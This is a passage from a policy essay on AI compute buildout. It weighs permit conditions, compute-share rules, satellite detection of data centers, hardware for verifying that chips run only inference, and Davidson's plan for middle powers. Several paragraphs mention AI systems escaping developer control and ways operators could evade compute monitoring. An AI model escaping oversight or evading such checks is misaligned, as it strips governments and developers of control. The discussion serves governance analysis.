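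Most of the people affected have no say. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, could remove officials who supported Meta's data center, but a clinic in Ghana that might benefit from cheaper AI had no vote, nor did anyone abroad who would share the danger. The rule adds up gains and losses whether or not the people who bear them agreed. Consulting them would give some indication of what they would risk for better access, though it would not show how likely a catastrophe is.

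### Moving construction without adding to it

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose avoiding part of the trade-off by changing where companies build. They distinguish an overall acceleration, in which the world's compute grows faster, from a relative one, in which democracies get a larger share of it. Only the first leaves less time for safety work. Sastry and colleagues also list redistributing AI among countries and changing its overall pace as separate policies.

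Allied governments would bring about the shift by issuing permits and arranging grid connections faster. The United States could also give preferential chip access to countries that meet shared standards for data center security. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the shift to improve safety, because a clear lead would put democracies under less pressure to cut corners. They also think governments that suppress bad news are more likely to cause accidents, and give Chernobyl as an example.

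The main weakness of speeding up construction in Germany relative to other countries is that faster German permits don't make anyone else build less. While chips are the bottleneck, each extra chip Germany buys leaves roughly one fewer for other buyers. But when power is the bottleneck, new grid connections let more chips run, so the overall buildout speeds up too. To rule that out, governments would need some limit on total computing capacity.

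The effect of faster construction also depends on where the chips would otherwise go. According to the paper, China has enough land and power for every chip it can plausibly make. Faster German construction would therefore mostly take chips from places such as Texas or Abu Dhabi. That could improve Germany's access and make American companies less dependent on the Gulf, but it would do little to widen the lead over China, the source of much of the safety benefit predicted in the paper.

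### Permits with safety and security conditions

A government can also offer fast approval only to builders that accept safety conditions. The most concrete example is an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on January 14, 2025. According to its text in the Federal Register (2025), the Defense and Energy departments were each to look for at least three sites on federal land and lease them for frontier AI data centers. The target was to start construction by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. In return, the leases would impose conditions on the companies:

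| Condition | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Follow federal standards for physical, supply-chain and computer security | Protect model weights and equipment |
| Sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help it evaluate models developed, run or stored at the site | Find dangerous abilities |
| Report investors and limit the role of any that the departments consider a security risk | Prevent foreign influence |
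| Plan to offer spare compute to startups and small firms on nondiscriminatory terms | Widen access |
| Secure enough new clean power to match the site's use hour by hour | Protect the grid and the climate |

These conditions addressed both risks only weakly. The companies had to cooperate with evaluations, but the order did not bar them from using a model that did badly. The offer of spare compute excluded capacity dedicated to frontier training and guaranteed nothing to users abroad.

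The conditions also did not last, because President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 through *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House objected to the old order's climate requirements and its rules on diversity, equity and inclusion, but the revocation also ended the security and testing conditions. The new order offered large data centers financial support and quicker environmental reviews without requiring them to let the government test their models. Safety conditions might last longer in a law of their own, without the climate and labor rules that also burden the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill.

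The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would offer builders more speed in return for stricter security. Its *Special Compute Zones* proposes areas where the government helps finance power plants and speeds up permits for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Companies would have to meet specific federal standards, including the highest level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. Government agencies would help screen staff and try to break into the sites to find weaknesses. IFP argues that a company that pays for strong security on its own falls behind its rivals, so the government should make security commercially worthwhile.

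This addresses theft well, though IFP admits that existing standards are not enough to stop the most sophisticated attackers. It does not address a model that escapes its own developer's control. IFP also wants these zones to reach tens or hundreds of gigawatts in total, so people who object to the speed of the buildout would get better security but also many more chips.

Builders have a strong reason to accept conditions in exchange for speed. By the Carnegie estimates, opening a one-gigawatt site a year earlier is worth more than $5 billion, so the company would come out ahead even if the conditions cost $2 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest speeding up projects that use clean energy or pay for grid upgrades, and a government could make model testing another condition.

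A condition on a data center does little if the government can't enforce it after the site opens. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers* recommends local permits that authorities can revoke at any time during the site's life if the operator breaks the conditions. A town can limit noise through such a permit, but it has no staff to judge whether a model is dangerous. It would have to rely on a national body, but Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets Trump's June order as a sign that officials wanted to see new models without formally approving them.

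New permits also do not cover existing data centers. A developer could train a model at an old site and use a new one only to serve it to customers. Biden's conditions would have covered the model once it was running at the new site, but by then the riskiest part of its development might be over.

### Reserving capacity for customers

Governments could leave construction alone and instead regulate how companies divide their compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes minimum shares for outside customers and for safety research, with the rest available for work on more capable models. Gan examines the group's example of 70% for customers and 25% for safety. He assumes that without the rule, a company would give 45% to customers, 5% to safety and 50% to capability research. The rule would therefore increase customers' share by more than half and cut capability research's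 share by nine-tenths. In his scenario, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so capability research would initially slow to about a third of its speed without the rule.

Fast construction would weaken this effect. If total compute grows fourfold a year, 5% of it will equal the original 50% after about 20 months. The company would then have as much research compute as when the rule began, though it would still be slower than if it had kept half. A government that wanted to hold research below a certain level would have to limit the amount of compute as well as the share.

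IFP suggests that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed a threshold would then get incentives to move compute from that research to customers, new applications or safety work. Customers and researchers would lose nothing until the danger appeared. However, somebody would have to notice in time that a company had crossed the threshold, and most of the evidence would be inside the company.

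Neither proposal guarantees anything to foreigners, since a company could give the whole customer share to Americans. A government could also reserve some inference, for example a tenth, for users abroad. This would help in a shortage, when a developer might serve Americans first and leave foreign customers only what remains. But Congress would have to put some foreigners ahead of Americans, and some of its members have considered putting Americans first for chips. A reserve would be useless during a ban like the one in June 2026 unless the law exempted it.

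All these rules depend on keeping customer capacity out of research, but operators can switch the same chips between serving customers and doing research. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a new data center first trains models and later serves customers. Slow connections between chips make it harder to switch back to one huge training run, but a company could still use the chips for smaller runs and experiments.

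A limit on those connections could make the separation more reliable. A model answers a question by passing data forward through its layers, while ordinary training also sends corrections back. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes network equipment that would let data flow only from the chips holding early layers to those holding later ones. This equipment would probably need a custom design, and it is unclear how easily an operator could fool it. Inspectors could also look for jobs that use thousands of chips for many days, but an operator could disguise a large job as many small ones.

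Even if training and inference were perfectly separated, a company could still use inference to write training data for its next model or to run thousands of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem because it would reserve compute for outside customers, not for inference in general. The regulator would then have to check who receives the answers, which is easier to audit, through sales records, than the type of calculation. A company might still invent customers or sell to a subsidiary.

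### Large data centers as a point of oversight

Big data centers are hard to hide, so regulators can oversee a few enormous sites more easily than the same number of chips scattered across thousands of buildings.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before inspectors would miss it. Satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. Sites a tenth as large have cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

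Public records of AI chips are far from complete. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, but its catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of them. Other records identify the owners of most of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips may remain unaccounted for. Faster construction adds chips to track, though this need not be a serious problem if governments record each chip as it leaves one of the few factories that can make it.

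The advantage of large sites also shrinks as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, work that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 1,200 in four years and could fit in an ordinary-looking building. Visible data centers can help governments monitor frontier AI, but they give only a few years of control over any particular ability.

A building's exterior does not show what its chips are computing, so large sites make oversight easier only if governments can also send in inspectors, examine records or install monitoring equipment. The permitting process is a good opportunity to require this access. But a handful of giant sites would also be easier for one government or company to dominate than many smaller ones, and Sastry and colleagues warn that control over compute can centralize power.

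### Making dangerous models less harmful

Leicht's first remedy in *Cut Off*, which doesn't involve data centers, is to protect society against the harm that models could do, so that developers and governments have less reason to restrict them. Countries could repair vulnerable software, prepare for disease outbreaks and have manufacturers of biological materials check what their customers order. Developers could then release a model with strong biological skills to more people, because criminals would find it harder to turn its advice into a weapon.

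In terms of the decision rule, this makes some catastrophes less likely and less harmful while increasing access. It works whether construction is fast or slow, so both sides have a reason to support it. Leicht also wants developers to use better monitoring against distillation before governments impose broader restrictions. Countries that import AI should secure their own data centers so that running models there is less risky for American companies.

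Better defenses are most convincing as a remedy for misuse with a known method. They help less against an AI system that escapes control, because it could look for weaknesses people had not fixed. They also take time to put in place. The first Mythos users found serious software flaws faster than maintainers could repair them, so a new model can arrive before society is ready for the previous one. And better defenses would not stop the American government from restricting access for political reasons.

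### Davidson's plan for middle powers

Tom Davidson, who researches the effects of advanced AI, expects American companies to develop superintelligence in American data centers. He fears the United States could then produce as much as 99% of the world's economic output and ignore everyone else. He proposes a two-stage plan for countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea.

In the first, these middle powers try to keep their economic and military influence as AI advances. They insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they host secure data centers, support American foreign policy and supply the chips and equipment the United States needs to compete with China. They also use AI widely and invest in its developers, so that cutting them off would be costly. Davidson thinks that access alone might keep them prosperous,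 because AI needs factories, workers and local knowledge to create value, and most of these are outside the United States.

The threat behind these requests is that the allies would send their chips and equipment to China instead if the United States refused them frontier access and China offered it. Later, they might demand a way to disable or destroy American data centers that they could use if the United States broke its promise.

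The second stage is a backup in case the United States gains overwhelming power anyway. The middle powers would ask for a pause, and for a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush them. Davidson admits that this design would be very hard to verify. It could also require the United States to hand over lasting control to AI, since the commitment would not protect the middle powers if Americans could reverse it by retraining the system. He suggests limiting the commitment to perhaps two years, which would cover the period of fastest change.

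The plan implies fast building in the middle powers, because countries with data centers have something to offer, but not fast building everywhere. Davidson expects these countries to lose influence as the United States pulls ahead, so slower American progress would give them more time to negotiate. New sites in Britain or Japan would help them most if they replaced American ones. If the new sites only gave American developers more compute, the United States might reach superintelligence sooner, and the host countries would have less time to secure guarantees. Davidson acknowledges that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could speed up its development, but he hopes they would press the United States and China to slow down.

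The threat to turn to China is the plan's most dangerous part. Carrying it out would strengthen the second-largest competitor and make a joint slowdown harder. Even a country that only prepared to carry it out might lose the American access it wanted to protect, because access to restricted models such as Mythos probably requires limits on ties to China.

A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, doubts that most middle powers could build data centers on a massive scale, and asks whether they would stay united or make separate deals with Washington. Davidson advises these countries against developing their own frontier models because he thinks catching up would be very hard, but *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of them could feasibly do so. This approach would require much faster construction than a plan based on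 buying access, and it would add another developer at the frontier.
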